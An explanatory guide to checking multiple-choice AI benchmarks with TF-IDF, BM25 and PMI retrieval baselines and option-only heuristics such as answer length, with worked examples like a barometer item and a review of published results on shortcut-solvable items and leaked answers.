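# Using TF-IDF retrieval baselines to check multiple-choice benchmarks

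## What the check is for and the ideas it uses

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them instantly. A retrieval baseline is a simple program for checking such a benchmark. It answers each question by searching a large body of text for every answer option and choosing the option whose words match most closely. It typically scores the matches with TF-IDF, a formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. If the program scores well, a system can answer many of the questions correctly without the reasoning they appear to require.

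### Items, solvers and scores

One question from a US school science exam asks which property of air a barometer measures, with the options speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. The question, its options and the record of which option is right make up an item. The question text is the stem, and the three wrong options are distractors. A solver is any program that picks an option, whether it counts words or runs a large language model.

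A solver's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. If it ties between several options and the right one is among them, it usually gets a fraction of a point, such as half for a two-way tie or a third for a three-way tie. Chance is the average score from random guessing, so it depends on the number of options. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) assembled a collection of 9,366 exam items. All but 39 had four options, and chance was 25.02%.

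People usually treat accuracy as a sign of ability, a habit that comes from school exams. Examiners write science questions for human pupils, and a pupil who gets most of them right has probably learned some science. A computer may reach the same answers in a different way, and then its score is weaker evidence of the skills the examiners wanted to test.

A solver can reach a correct answer by at least three routes. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes an item from a 2015–16 competition that asks how many chromosomes a human body cell contains. Anyone who remembers the number 46 can answer it. The main example in *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge* (Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, 2016) asks in which month New York State has its longest period of daylight. A person might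 work this out from several facts: New York is in the northern hemisphere, the longest day falls on the summer solstice, and the northern summer solstice is in June. A solver with enough text to search can answer the barometer item without memory or inference, because the words "air", "pressure" and "barometer" appear together in many sentences. A solver that gets all three items right earns three points, and the total doesn't show which route it used for each.

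It is hard to sort items in advance into those that need reasoning and those that do not. In *What's in an Explanation?*, Jansen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2016) classed about 23% of 432 elementary science items as retrieval and 77% as complex inference, but they also point out that the same question can need one fact or many, depending on the text at hand. If some web page gives the month of New York's longest day, the daylight item can be answered by lookup.

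In results from Jansen and colleagues, a search-based solver got about 40% right on a subset of 212 items. It got about half right on the items about processes, such as life cycles and food chains, which they had classed as complex inference. One of the two inference programs they tested got 36% right on those same items. Jansen and colleagues explain that some of the process items are about a single stage, so one sentence can be enough to answer them. There were only 26 process items, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a person's impression that an item needs reasoning does not reliably predict how a search program will do on it, so the practical way to find out is to run the search.

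### What a retrieval baseline does

The baseline searches a body of text, called the corpus, which might be Wikipedia, a set of textbooks or a large crawl of the web. For each option, the program joins the stem and the option into one query and sends it to a search engine. The engine returns the best-matching sentence or passage, along with a score for how well it matches. The program then picks the option with the highest score.

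The check relies on lexical overlap, which is the words two texts share, regardless of what the texts mean. The underlying assumption, as Khashabi and colleagues put it, is that the answers to many questions are explicitly stated somewhere, so a solver needs only a large enough corpus. This assumption holds for the barometer item. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), who introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, list several web sentences that their search program found for it, including "Air pressure is measured with a barometer."

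The same paper includes a question on which the method fails. The question is which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it, and the options are luster, mass, weight and hardness. The right answer is luster, but hardly anyone writes a sentence saying this, so the search has nothing to find. A second word-based solver also got the question wrong. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. It chose a wrong option because "mineral" often appears near "hardness" and "mass".

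A shortcut is a cue that lets a system pick the right option without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Whether lexical overlap is a shortcut depends on what that ability is. Finding the barometer sentence is the task itself if the benchmark is meant to test whether a system can find facts in a library, but it is a shortcut if the benchmark is presented as a test of reasoning.

### How text search became the baseline to beat

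The retrieval baseline gained its standing through work on school science exams at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. In 2014 the institute launched Project Aristo to build a system that could reliably answer grade-school science questions. One early attempt used Markov Logic Networks, which attach weights to logical rules so that a rule can be likely rather than certain. In *Exploring Markov Logic Networks for Question Answering*, Khot, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2015) extracted the rules automatically from roughly 47,000 sentences in study guides and web pages. The system then reasoned from those rules to an answer.

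One of their examples shows why this was hard. A fox grows thick fur as the season changes, and the question is what this helps the fox to do. The system had a rule that growing thicker fur in winter helps some animals to stay warm. Applied strictly, the rule fails because the stem doesn't mention winter, which is one of the rule's conditions. A program that only counts shared words scores the match slightly lower without "winter" but can still choose "keep warm".

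Khot and colleagues loosened the logic to allow partial matches of this sort. Then they compared their best version with a simple word-based method, which scored how well the words of the item matched the words of a single rule. The word-based method scored higher on three of the four question sets. It led by 57.4% to 50.3% on 108 development items and by about seven points on two larger sets, while the reasoner led by 52.7% to 51.5% on 68 unseen items. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the result is best read as a tie, which was disappointing given how much more complex the reasoner was. Khot and colleagues suspected that, with noisy and incomplete rules, their flexible reasoner was only approximating word matching. In a workshop version of the work, *Markov Logic Networks for Natural Language Question Answering*, Khot, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2015) conjectured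 that noisy input does more harm to more flexible relational models.

That word-based method worked on the extracted rules rather than ordinary text. The comparison with text search came the next year, when Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* that the earlier logic-based work "did not improve upon an information retrieval (IR) baseline". Khashabi and colleagues give the figures for 129 fourth-grade items from the New York Regents exams, the state's standardized tests. The Markov Logic reasoner scored 47.5%, text search 58.5% and the PMI solver 60.7%. Their own new reasoner, TableILP, which chains together facts from tables, scored 61.5%. With so few items, a gap had to be about nine points to be significant at the 95% level, so text search did significantly better than the Markov Logic reasoner,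 but TableILP's three-point lead over text search was not significant.

Plain search caught up with TableILP largely because it could draw on far more text. When Khashabi and colleagues ran the same kind of search over TableILP's own tables, with the rows written out as sentences, it scored only 51.2%, ten points below TableILP. Anyone who reports that "search beat reasoning" should therefore say which text was searched.

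The Allen AI Science Challenge, a public competition that ended in February 2016, produced similar results on a larger scale. It drew 780 teams, whose systems answered eighth-grade science questions. Chance was 25%. The organizers' own search over Wikipedia scored 40.7% on the final test, and the winner scored 59.31%. Schoenick and colleagues report that all three prize-winning systems gained most from retrieval, and the winner estimated that his system's search component could score as much as 55% alone. The rest came largely from superficial features of the questions, such as the length of the options. All three systems failed a question about what scientists can learn from earthquakes about the planet's history. One of the wrong options correctly gives the date when the dinosaurs died out, which has nothing to do with earthquakes.

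In 2018, Clark and colleagues introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, arguing that simple algorithms could solve large portions of tests written for people and therefore dominated the scores. This gave researchers a reason to keep refining word-matching methods and to neglect the harder questions. On the new benchmark's Easy set, plain text search still outscored the neural solvers of the day.

Those neural solvers had little in common with today's reasoning models. A neural inference solver of 2018 turned the stem and one option into a statement and used a search engine to fetch sentences that resembled it. A trained network then scored how strongly each sentence supported the statement, and the solver picked the option with the best-supported statement. The network could not use evidence that the search had missed, and Clark and colleagues give this as part of the reason such solvers did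 poorly on hard items. A reasoning model today is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it may answer without searching any text. The 2018 result is good evidence about those items and solvers, but finding out how a current model compares with the same baseline requires running the comparison again.

### Solvable items and a model's actual method

A high baseline score shows that word matching can solve many of a benchmark's items, but not how a particular language model solves them. For example, if text search gets 60% of the items right and a model gets 62%, the nearly equal scores don't establish that the model is just matching words.

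On the 129 Regents items, text search and TableILP scored only three points apart. Khashabi and colleagues looked at the 52 items that search got wrong. If TableILP had been doing the same thing as search, it should have failed on most of these too, but it scored 47.6%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. By subtraction, it must have scored about 71% on the other 77 items. The two solvers therefore tended to get the same items right, but their mistakes were far from identical.

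They also tried changing the distractors. For each of 108 development items, they put the stem into a web search engine and used words that came up often in the results as the new wrong options. The item about New York's longest day now had "eastern", "history" and "years" as options beside June. This makes the question much easier for a person, since only one option is a month, but harder for a solver that relies on which words occur together. The PMI solver lost a third of its score, text search lost about a fifth, and TableILP lost about an eighth, so TableILP depended less on word association than the other two did.

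A model may also do well on items that defeat text search without reasoning as a person would, since it can use other shortcuts, or methods that are neither shortcuts nor human. By 2019 the Aristo system, which by then relied heavily on language models, scored 91.6% on the multiple-choice part of the eighth-grade Regents exam, excluding questions with diagrams. Clark and colleagues did not claim that it answered questions as a person would, and thought it was probably using different methods. Even a right answer can have a bad explanation. Jansen and colleagues mention an error analysis in which both search-based and inference solvers gave completely incorrect explanations about 20% of the time.

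### The order of work

Someone checking a benchmark examines the items before the model. They first build the retrieval baseline by choosing a corpus and a scoring formula and running every item through the search. Next, they try heuristics that use only the item's text, such as always picking the longest option. These take minutes to write and reveal giveaways in the wording that a search could miss or pick up by accident.

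The evaluator then compares all these scores with chance and with the scores of the models that the benchmark is supposed to rank. A high baseline score can come from easy items, weak models, or a selection process that favored certain kinds of items. A low score also needs careful interpretation, because a poor corpus or a badly built search will produce one just as a hard benchmark will.

Testing the model itself makes sense only after that, because it takes more work than running a search and the earlier steps show which cues are worth altering. The test consists of altering items and checking whether the model's answers follow the words or the meaning. The last step is to change the benchmark by removing the items that the baseline solves, rewriting them, or reporting them separately. Clark and colleagues reported them separately in 2018, when they split their collection into an Easy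 set and a Challenge set.

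## Building the retrieval baseline

The text-search solver that Clark and colleagues ran in 2018 is simple enough to rebuild in a day or two. They used Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. For each item, the procedure is:

1. Join the stem and one option into a single query. For the barometer item, the first query is "Which property of air does a barometer measure? speed".
2. Send the query to the search engine, which ranks the sentences in the corpus by how well they match.
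3. Go down the ranking to the first sentence that shares at least one content word with the stem and at least one with the option. Content words are those left after removing stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".
4. Record the score of that sentence and save the sentence itself. If no sentence qualifies, record a zero.
5. Repeat for every other option.
6. Choose the option with the highest score. If several options share the highest score, record all of them.

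Saving the sentence and entering a zero are additions to the published description. The saved sentences show why the solver chose each option, which helps in the later search for leaked answers.

Ties need a fixed rule because many programs silently break them by taking the first option, which makes the solver's score depend partly on where the examiners put the right answers. Fractional credit avoids this. Turney (2017) points out in *Leveraging Term Banks for Answering Complex Questions* that it also equals the average score a solver would get by breaking the tie at random.

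The query has to include the stem because the options alone carry little information. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) measured how much the stem helps, using a related method. They compared texts by meaning rather than by shared words, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. For each item, they retrieved Wikipedia passages and found the option that the largest share of the passages resembled. On four-option science questions from the SciQ collection, that option was correct 34.0% of the time when the query contained only the options, and 68.7% when it also contained the stem.

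Text search is little help on items with options such as "left" and "right", or "two" and "three", because these words appear in sentences on every subject. Zotos and colleagues removed 61 of 1,000 SciQ items because the distractors were numbers or named no clear concept. When checking a benchmark, it is better to keep such items in the total and report how many there are, since a score computed without them no longer covers the whole benchmark.

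### Scoring a match

The search engine uses a formula to score how well each sentence matches. Clark and colleagues (2018) report using Elasticsearch's score but do not give its formula. It could be TF-IDF or BM25, because Elasticsearch changed its default from a TF-IDF formula to BM25 in 2016. Calling their solver a text-search or retrieval baseline is therefore safer than calling it a TF-IDF baseline.

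Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019) used TF-IDF itself for *HEAD-QA*, a benchmark of questions from Spanish exams for specialist healthcare posts. They built one query per option in the same way, but scored the queries by comparing TF-IDF weights, using the retriever from DrQA, an existing question-answering system.

TF-IDF multiplies two numbers for each word. Term frequency (TF) measures how often the word occurs in a given text, and inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare it is across the corpus. A "document" here is whatever unit the engine retrieves, which may be a single sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define them as follows for a word *t* and a document *d*:

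$$\text{tf}(t,d) = 1 + \log_{10}\text{count}(t,d) \qquad\qquad \text{idf}(t) = \log_{10}\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

Here *N* is the number of documents in the corpus and df(*t*) is the number that contain the word. If the word does not occur in the document, its term frequency is zero. The logarithm keeps repetition from counting too much, so a word that occurs ten times gets a term frequency of 2, not 10. A word that occurs in every document has an IDF of zero and adds nothing to the match.

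The weight *w* of a word is its TF times its IDF. To compare a query *q* with a document, the program multiplies the two weights of each shared word, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists of weights. The result is the cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical proportions:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{\sum_t w(t,q)\,w(t,d)}{\sqrt{\sum_t w(t,q)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t w(t,d)^2}}$$

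Some reported TF-IDF baselines don't divide by the lengths. *How Can AI Find My Model?* (2026), a study of searching for simulation models, used only the sum of products. Turney used a variant that rescales both TF and IDF to lie between 0 and 1. These variants can give different answers to the same item, so a report should state the formula.

BM25 also adds up the IDF weights of the matched words, but it treats repetition and length differently:

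$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{\text{count}(t,d)}{\text{count}(t,d) + k\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{average } |d|}\right)}$$

Here |*d*| is the number of words in the document. The constant *k* controls how quickly repetition stops mattering. With *k* = 1.2 and a document of average length, the fraction is 0.45 if a word occurs once, 0.63 if it occurs twice and 0.89 if it occurs ten times. It never reaches 1. The constant *b* sets how heavily the formula penalizes long documents, from 0 for no penalty to 1 for the full penalty.

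Some versions multiply the fraction by *k* + 1. This raises every score by the same factor, so it does not change which option scores highest. Versions also calculate IDF differently, which can change the result when two options have similar scores.

### The barometer item by hand

The following invented corpus has 10,000 sentences averaging eight words each. The table gives the number of sentences that contain each relevant word. The program treats "measures" and "measure" as the same word and ignores stop words.

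| Word | Sentences containing it | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| barometer, hygrometer, anemometer | 10 each | 3.0 |
| humidity | 50 | 2.3 |
| property, thermometer | 100 each | 2.0 |
| pressure, speed | 200 each | 1.7 |
| temperature | 400 | 1.4 |
| measure | 500 | 1.3 |
| air | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The stem adds four content words to every query: "property", "air", "barometer" and "measure". The next table shows the best sentence for each option, the weights of the matched words and the match's score under three methods. BM25 uses *k* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75.

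| Option | Best sentence | Matched words | Sum | BM25 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed | An anemometer measures the speed of the air. | measure 1.3, speed 1.7, air 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.82 | 0.34 |
| pressure | A barometer measures the pressure of the air. | barometer 3.0, measure 1.3, pressure 1.7, air 1.0 | 7.0 | 3.18 | 0.89 |
| humidity | A hygrometer measures the humidity of the air. | measure 1.3, humidity 2.3, air 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.09 | 0.42 |
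| temperature | A thermometer measures the temperature of the air. | measure 1.3, temperature 1.4, air 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.68 | 0.38 |

"Pressure" ranks first on all three scores. The four sentences have the same structure, and each contains "measures", "air" and its own option. Only the pressure sentence also contains "barometer", the rarest word in the stem, which is worth 3.0 by itself.

The example also shows why the solver requires a sentence to share a word with both the stem and the option. Suppose the corpus includes the sentence "A barometer measures a property of the air." It matches all four words of the stem, for a sum of 7.3, more than the pressure sentence gets. Without the requirement, it would be the best match for every option, and the plain sum and BM25 would both give a four-way tie. Cosine similarity would choose "temperature", because that word has the lowest weight of the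 four options and its absence from the sentence lowers the score the least. With the requirement, the solver skips the sentence because it contains none of the options.

An evaluator can make the rule stricter by counting only option words that are not already in the stem. Otherwise, if the stem contains "air" and the option is "air pressure", the word "air" alone satisfies both halves of the rule. For their neural solvers, Clark and colleagues went further and required the sentence to contain the answer option. They also dropped sentences that were over 300 characters, contained a negation or looked like noise.

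### Two biases in the score

The formulas have biases unrelated to whether an option is right, including one toward options with rare words. In the table, the sentences for speed, humidity and temperature all match in the same way, but humidity scores highest of the three on the plain sum because fewer sentences contain the word. This does no harm while the corpus contains the barometer sentence. If that sentence were missing and the best one for pressure were "A gauge measures the pressure of the air", pressure would score 4.0 and humidity would win with 4.6 because it is the rarer word.

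The other bias favors long options, since each extra word is another chance to match. Suppose the examiners had written "speed and direction of the wind" instead of "speed", and the corpus contained the sentence "They measure air temperature, wind speed and direction." If "wind" and "direction" occur in 200 sentences each, the matched words are "measure", "air", "wind", "speed" and "direction", and their weights add up to 7.4. This is more than the 7.0 for "pressure", although the sentence has nothing to do with barometers.

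BM25 makes the same mistake here, scoring the long option above pressure by 3.36 to 3.18, because it corrects for the length of the retrieved sentence but not for the length of the query. Cosine similarity divides by both lengths and scores pressure higher, by 0.89 to 0.63. Another remedy is to divide the sum by the number of content words in the query, as Turney does in his solver. Pressure then gets 7.0/5 = 1.40 and the long option 7.4/7 = 1.06. However, this division can overcorrect and favor short options.

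The length bias matters especially when right answers tend to be longer than wrong ones, because a search that favors long options then scores higher for a reason unrelated to the corpus. Running the baseline with and without a correction for query length shows whether the bias affects the score.

### The PMI solver

The PMI solver that Clark and colleagues also ran in 2018 compares parts of the stem with parts of the option, instead of looking for one sentence that matches the whole query. For two words or phrases *x* and *y*, the formula is:

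$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The numerator is the probability that *x* and *y* occur within the same ten-word window, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. From the stem and each option, the solver extracts single words, two-word and three-word phrases, and pairs of words with a gap between them. For each option, it averages the PMI of every pairing of a piece of the stem with a piece of the option, then chooses the option with the highest average.

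In a hypothetical corpus of a million windows, "barometer" occurs in 100 and "pressure" in 2,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would share 0.2 windows on average. If they actually share 40, the ratio of actual to expected is 200, and the PMI, which is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is 2.3. If "humidity" occurs in 500 windows and shares one with "barometer", the ratio is 20 and the PMI is 1.3.

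Because the solver takes an average, an option does not score higher just by having more words. Rare words are still a problem, because a word that occurs in only 50 windows and shares one with "barometer", perhaps by accident, gets the same PMI of 2.3 as "pressure", which shares 40. Pairs that never occur together also need a rule, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common solution is to ignore pairs below a minimum count.

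The PMI solver is worth running because it can answer questions that no single sentence in the corpus answers, and it needs only word counts from that same corpus. The two solvers' scores should be reported separately, because counting an item as solved when either solver gets it right gives a higher total than either would score alone. Even two random guessers would score well above chance by that measure.

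### Choosing the settings

Neither TF-IDF nor BM25 is clearly better. Jurafsky and Martin call BM25 slightly more powerful, and *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) supports this for legal texts, where BM25 placed 63.63% of the relevant passages in its top five results and TF-IDF placed 61%. *Beyond Context Windows* (2026) found the opposite when agents searched long prose descriptions of datasets. For financial data, BM25 scored 0.358 and TF-IDF 0.396 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, a gap the paper attributes to the way BM25 limits the weight of repeated words.

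That explanation hardly applies to a solver that searches single sentences, because a content word rarely occurs twice in one sentence. There, the formulas differ mainly in how they treat length. BM25 is a sensible default because most search software includes it, and TF-IDF with cosine similarity is a useful second run because it handles long options differently. If the two scores are far apart, the reason can usually be found in the saved sentences.

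BM25 also requires values for *k* and *b*. The standard values vary, so "BM25 with default settings" is not a full description. Jurafsky and Martin cite a recommendation of 1.2 to 2 for *k* and 0.75 for *b*. *IdioLink* (2026), a benchmark for finding idioms by meaning, tried 25 combinations and settled on 0.9 and 0.4, which are the defaults in another family of search tools. Anyone who tunes the values should use a separate set of items, as *IdioLink* did, because tuning on the test items inflates the baseline.

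How the program splits text into words can matter more than the formula. In *MultiReQA*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran BM25 on eight sets of questions with two ways of preparing the text. One split it into ordinary words and left them unchanged. The other standardized the text and broke unusual words into smaller pieces. On questions people had typed into Google, the second method raised the share with a correct sentence in first place from 10% to 25%. It did better on seven of the eight sets, though most of the gains were much smaller. A baseline that treats "Barometer" and "barometer" as different words is broken, and its low score is not evidence about the benchmark.

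A related choice is whether to use a stemmer, which cuts words down to a common root so that "measures", "measured" and "measuring" all match. This helps with exam questions, which rarely use the same verb forms as the sentences that answer them. But stemming can also merge words that a question is meant to distinguish. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "organ" and "organism" to "organ", so the baseline would treat them as the same word in a biology question with both among its options.

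Search engines used to delete stop words before searching. Jurafsky and Martin note that this practice is now much less common, partly because IDF already gives such words almost no weight. The solver still needs a stop list for its overlap rule, because otherwise a sentence that shares only "the" with the stem would qualify.

#### Sentences or whole articles

Clark and colleagues searched sentences, while Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez searched whole Wikipedia articles. For the barometer item, sentences work better. An article about weather instruments is likely to mention barometers, pressure, humidity, temperature and wind speed, so it matches all four options about equally well. A sentence usually mentions only one or two of these, and the words in it are more likely to be related.

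Searching whole articles has an advantage over searching single sentences when the evidence is spread out. A medical question may describe a patient's age, symptoms and history, and an article about the disease might mention all of them with the diagnosis, though no single sentence will. Article search can also match words that appear far apart. The DrQA retriever partly corrects for this by counting pairs of neighboring words, so that "blood pressure" matches better than "blood" and "pressure" in separate paragraphs.

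Passages of a few sentences are a compromise, but their best length is hard to predict. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used BM25 to supply a language model with passages from engineering handbooks. Passages that followed the handbooks' sections helped the original model more than fixed 1,000-character blocks did. After the researchers trained it further on exam questions, the fixed blocks helped more. A retrieval baseline has no model to read the passages, so this result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to try two lengths.

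#### Negated stems

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge includes the question "Which item below is not made from a material grown in nature?" The options are a cotton shirt, a wooden chair, a plastic spoon and a grass basket. Word matching can't account for the "not". The search finds sentences that connect cotton and wood with natural materials, so it tends to reject the plastic spoon, which is the right answer. On items like this, the baseline can do worse than chance.

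A simple way to handle negated questions is to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever the stem contains "not", "except" or "least". This is easy to justify, since a person reading the question would do the same, but it is unreliable because an option can score low just because the corpus seldom mentions it. The cleanest approach is to run the plain solver on all items and the reversed version on the negated ones, and report both results. If the benchmark has only a few negated items, the choice of solver will barely affect the total score.

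### Choosing the corpus

The corpus probably affects the score more than any of these settings. In 2018, Clark and colleagues used a 280-gigabyte web crawl. They also released the ARC Corpus, which has 14 million science-related sentences in 1.4 gigabytes. When they switched the same solver from the web crawl to the ARC Corpus, its score on the Easy set fell from 74.5% to 62.6%. This drop overstates how much better the larger corpus is, because the Easy set includes every item that the solver had got right with the web crawl.

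The ARC researchers built the ARC Corpus by writing about 100 search templates for 80 topics in the US school science curriculum. One template combined astronomical terms with the word "astronomy". They ran the queries through a major search engine, collected the top documents, removed duplicates and split the text into sentences. They judged about three-quarters of a sample of 805 documents to be relevant to science. They then added dictionary definitions, science articles from Simple Wikipedia and other science sentences. The corpus contains 99.8% of the words in the ARC questions.

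This method works for almost any subject, as long as the query templates come from a syllabus or list of topics and not from the test items. Queries written from the items would collect pages that answer those items, and the baseline would score higher than it would with an independently chosen corpus.

A larger corpus is not always better. Zotos and colleagues compared three sources: Wikipedia (41.5 million passages), BEIR (50.5 million varied passages, including news and forum posts), and open-access textbooks (542 to 3,828 passages per subject). Right answers tended to be more common than distractors in Wikipedia and the textbooks, but not consistently in BEIR, the largest of the three. The researchers concluded that relevance to the subject matters much more than size. Their method matches meanings rather than words, and their main results ignore the stem, so this is only indirect evidence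 about a word-matching solver. Still, a few textbooks take little compute to search and make a good first test.

General web text is useful because it may state the same fact in dozens of ways, one of which may match the wording of the question. But it also contains more junk. Turney started with a web crawl the same size as the one Clark and colleagues used and kept only sentences containing common English words, which removed non-English text and fragments of menus and code. This left 1.75 billion sentences.

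For most checks, it makes sense to use one subject-specific corpus and one broad corpus, and to publish both scores. An evaluator who tries six corpora and reports only the best score has tuned the baseline to the test.

### Removing leaked answers

A corpus can contain the test itself, often with the answers, because school exams are posted on revision sites and public benchmarks end up in web crawls. The baseline then finds leaked answers instead of measuring whether ordinary text gives the answer away. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) left BM25 out of its final comparison because of a similar problem, direct overlap between the text to be searched and the test queries.

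A leaked page that prints a question with all its options matches the query for each option about equally, so it may only add noise. A leaked flashcard that prints the stem followed by the right answer does much more damage, because it matches the query for the right option almost perfectly, and much more closely than it matches the others.

A related problem arises when people write the questions from the corpus. In *FormBench* (2026), a patent-search benchmark, the queries come from the passages the search should find. The paper acknowledges that this makes shared wording and a strong BM25 score unsurprising. If a benchmark's questions come from a particular textbook, the evaluator should run the baseline with and without that book in the corpus.

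Exact copies are easy to find. To keep exam questions out of their training data, Hwang and colleagues lowercased each question, deleted everything except letters and numbers, and looked for identical strings. This removed 711 of 4,289 questions from the pool. The same method works on a corpus, but the program should look for the stem anywhere within a page, since the page will contain other text.

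Exact matching misses reworded questions. Each exam that Hwang and colleagues studied had 50 questions, with 40 taken directly from a question bank and five modified from questions in it. The originals of those five stayed in the training data because their wording was different. To catch more of these, the program can flag for human review any page that shares a long run of words, such as eight in a row, with a stem. Short stems and stock phrases like "which of the following best describes" will cause false alarms.

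It also helps to remove whole pages of exercises. Hwang and colleagues discarded handbook pages with four or more labels such as "Q." or "Prob.", and pages with "problems", "exercises" or "homework" in the first 500 characters. For web text, the equivalent is to exclude a list of quiz, flashcard and exam-preparation sites. Guo and colleagues mention that TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, excluded trivia websites from its evidence. Using a crawl from before the benchmark's release keeps out copies of the benchmark, but not copies of older exams that the benchmark draws on.

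The cleaning should remove only text that comes from the item itself. "A barometer measures air pressure" gives away the answer to the barometer item, but it should stay because it is an ordinary statement of fact, and the baseline is meant to find such sentences. To check for copied items, a person can read the saved winning sentences for about 100 correctly answered items and mark any that look like a copied question. The evaluator then removes the pages those sentences came from, runs the solver again, and reports the score before and after.

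## Adding heuristics that use only the question and its options

Cleaning the corpus deals with leaked answers, but some items can be guessed from the question and options alone. For example, the right option may be the longest, or the only one that repeats a word from the stem. A retrieval score is therefore hard to interpret without scores from a few simpler programs that use only this text.

A text search can miss clues in the answer options that a language model can use. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option items from an exam for Ukrainian judges and searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. The search found exactly one of the four options in 19.6% of the items, and that option was right 65.1% of the time, for an overall score of 12.8%. Chance was 25%, so someone who ran only this search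 might have concluded that the exam was hard to answer using shortcuts. But Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, got 38.3% right when it saw the options without the question.

The 12.8% score is lower than it needs to be because it counts an item as wrong whenever the search found no match or several. Guessing on those items would have raised the score to about 33%, and fractional credit for ties is meant to reflect this. Even then, the search through all of Ukrainian law would have scored lower than the language model did with the options alone.

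### The rules and their formulas

Each rule gives every option *o* a score *f*(*o*) and picks the option with the highest score. In the invented example below, the stem is "Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden spoon in the same room?" and the last option is right.

| Option | Characters | Words shared with the stem | Average similarity to the other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal is colder than wood | 25 | 3 | 0.47 |
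| Metal is heavier than wood | 26 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Metal is harder than wood | 25 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Heat leaves the hand faster through metal | 41 | 2 | 0.09 |

**Fixed position.** The program always picks the same position, so *f*(*o*) is 1 for the option in that position and 0 for the rest. Its score is the share of items whose right answer is in that position. In the judges' exam, the right answer was A in 28.9% of items and D in 21.5%, so always answering A beat chance by almost four percentage points. Shuffling the options removes this cue.

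**Longest or shortest option.** Setting *f*(*o*) = |*o*|, the number of characters in the option, picks the longest option, and −|*o*| picks the shortest. Picking the longest gets the spoon item right. Correct answers often need a qualification to be strictly true, which makes them longer, and educators know to watch for this. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) uses a list of 19 rules for writing exam questions, one of which is that all the options should have similar length and detail.

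The length rule is worth running in both directions, picking the shortest option as well as the longest. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked at HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with made-up ones. The accurate answers average 2.3 words and the made-up ones 11.2, so the shortest option in this benchmark is usually right.

**Most words shared with the stem.** If *G*(*x*) is the set of words and short word sequences in a text *x*, the score is the number that the option and the stem have in common:

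$$f(o) = |G(o) \cap G(\text{stem})|$$

The 19 rules also forbid a right answer that repeats words from the stem. In the spoon item, a wrong option repeats "colder", so the overlap rule fails. If question writers often put the stem's words in distractors, this rule will score below chance, and a solver could score higher by picking the option with the least overlap.

**Least or most similar to the other options.** To compare two options, the program divides the number of words they share by the number of different words they contain between them, a measure known as Jaccard similarity. It then averages this over the other options:

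$$\bar{J}(o) = \text{average over } o' \neq o \text{ of } \frac{|G(o) \cap G(o')|}{|G(o) \cup G(o')|}$$

The odd-one-out rule uses *f*(*o*) = −*J̄*(*o*), and the opposite rule, which picks the most typical option, uses *f*(*o*) = *J̄*(*o*). The table counts single words only. The first two options share four of their six distinct words, for a similarity of 0.67, while the first and last share one of eleven, for a similarity of 0.09. The odd-one-out rule therefore picks the last option, which is the correct answer.

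The two similarity rules detect opposite habits among question writers. Some write one distractor and then vary it, as in the spoon item, which makes the right answer stand out. Others write the right answer first and change one part of it to make each distractor, so the right answer shares something with every other option.

None of these rules solves the barometer item. Its options are four different single words, none of which appears in the stem, so the overlap and similarity rules produce four-way ties. The longest option, "temperature", and the shortest, "speed", are both wrong. Text search solves the item easily, so an evaluator needs both kinds of baseline.

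### How much the rules find

On most benchmarks these rules score only a little above chance. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) ran five of them (all but fixed position) on six benchmarks of questions about videos. The rules scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model that can process video, scored higher still when it received the stem and options but no video. Three of the benchmarks show the range:

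| Benchmark | Items | Chance | Best rule | Model without video | Model with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 500 | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% |
| Perception Test | 454 | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% |

According to the paper's appendix, the "best rule" column gives the best of the five rules, chosen separately for each benchmark after seeing the scores. Piercy and colleagues call this an oracle upper bound, since no solver could know in advance which rule to use.

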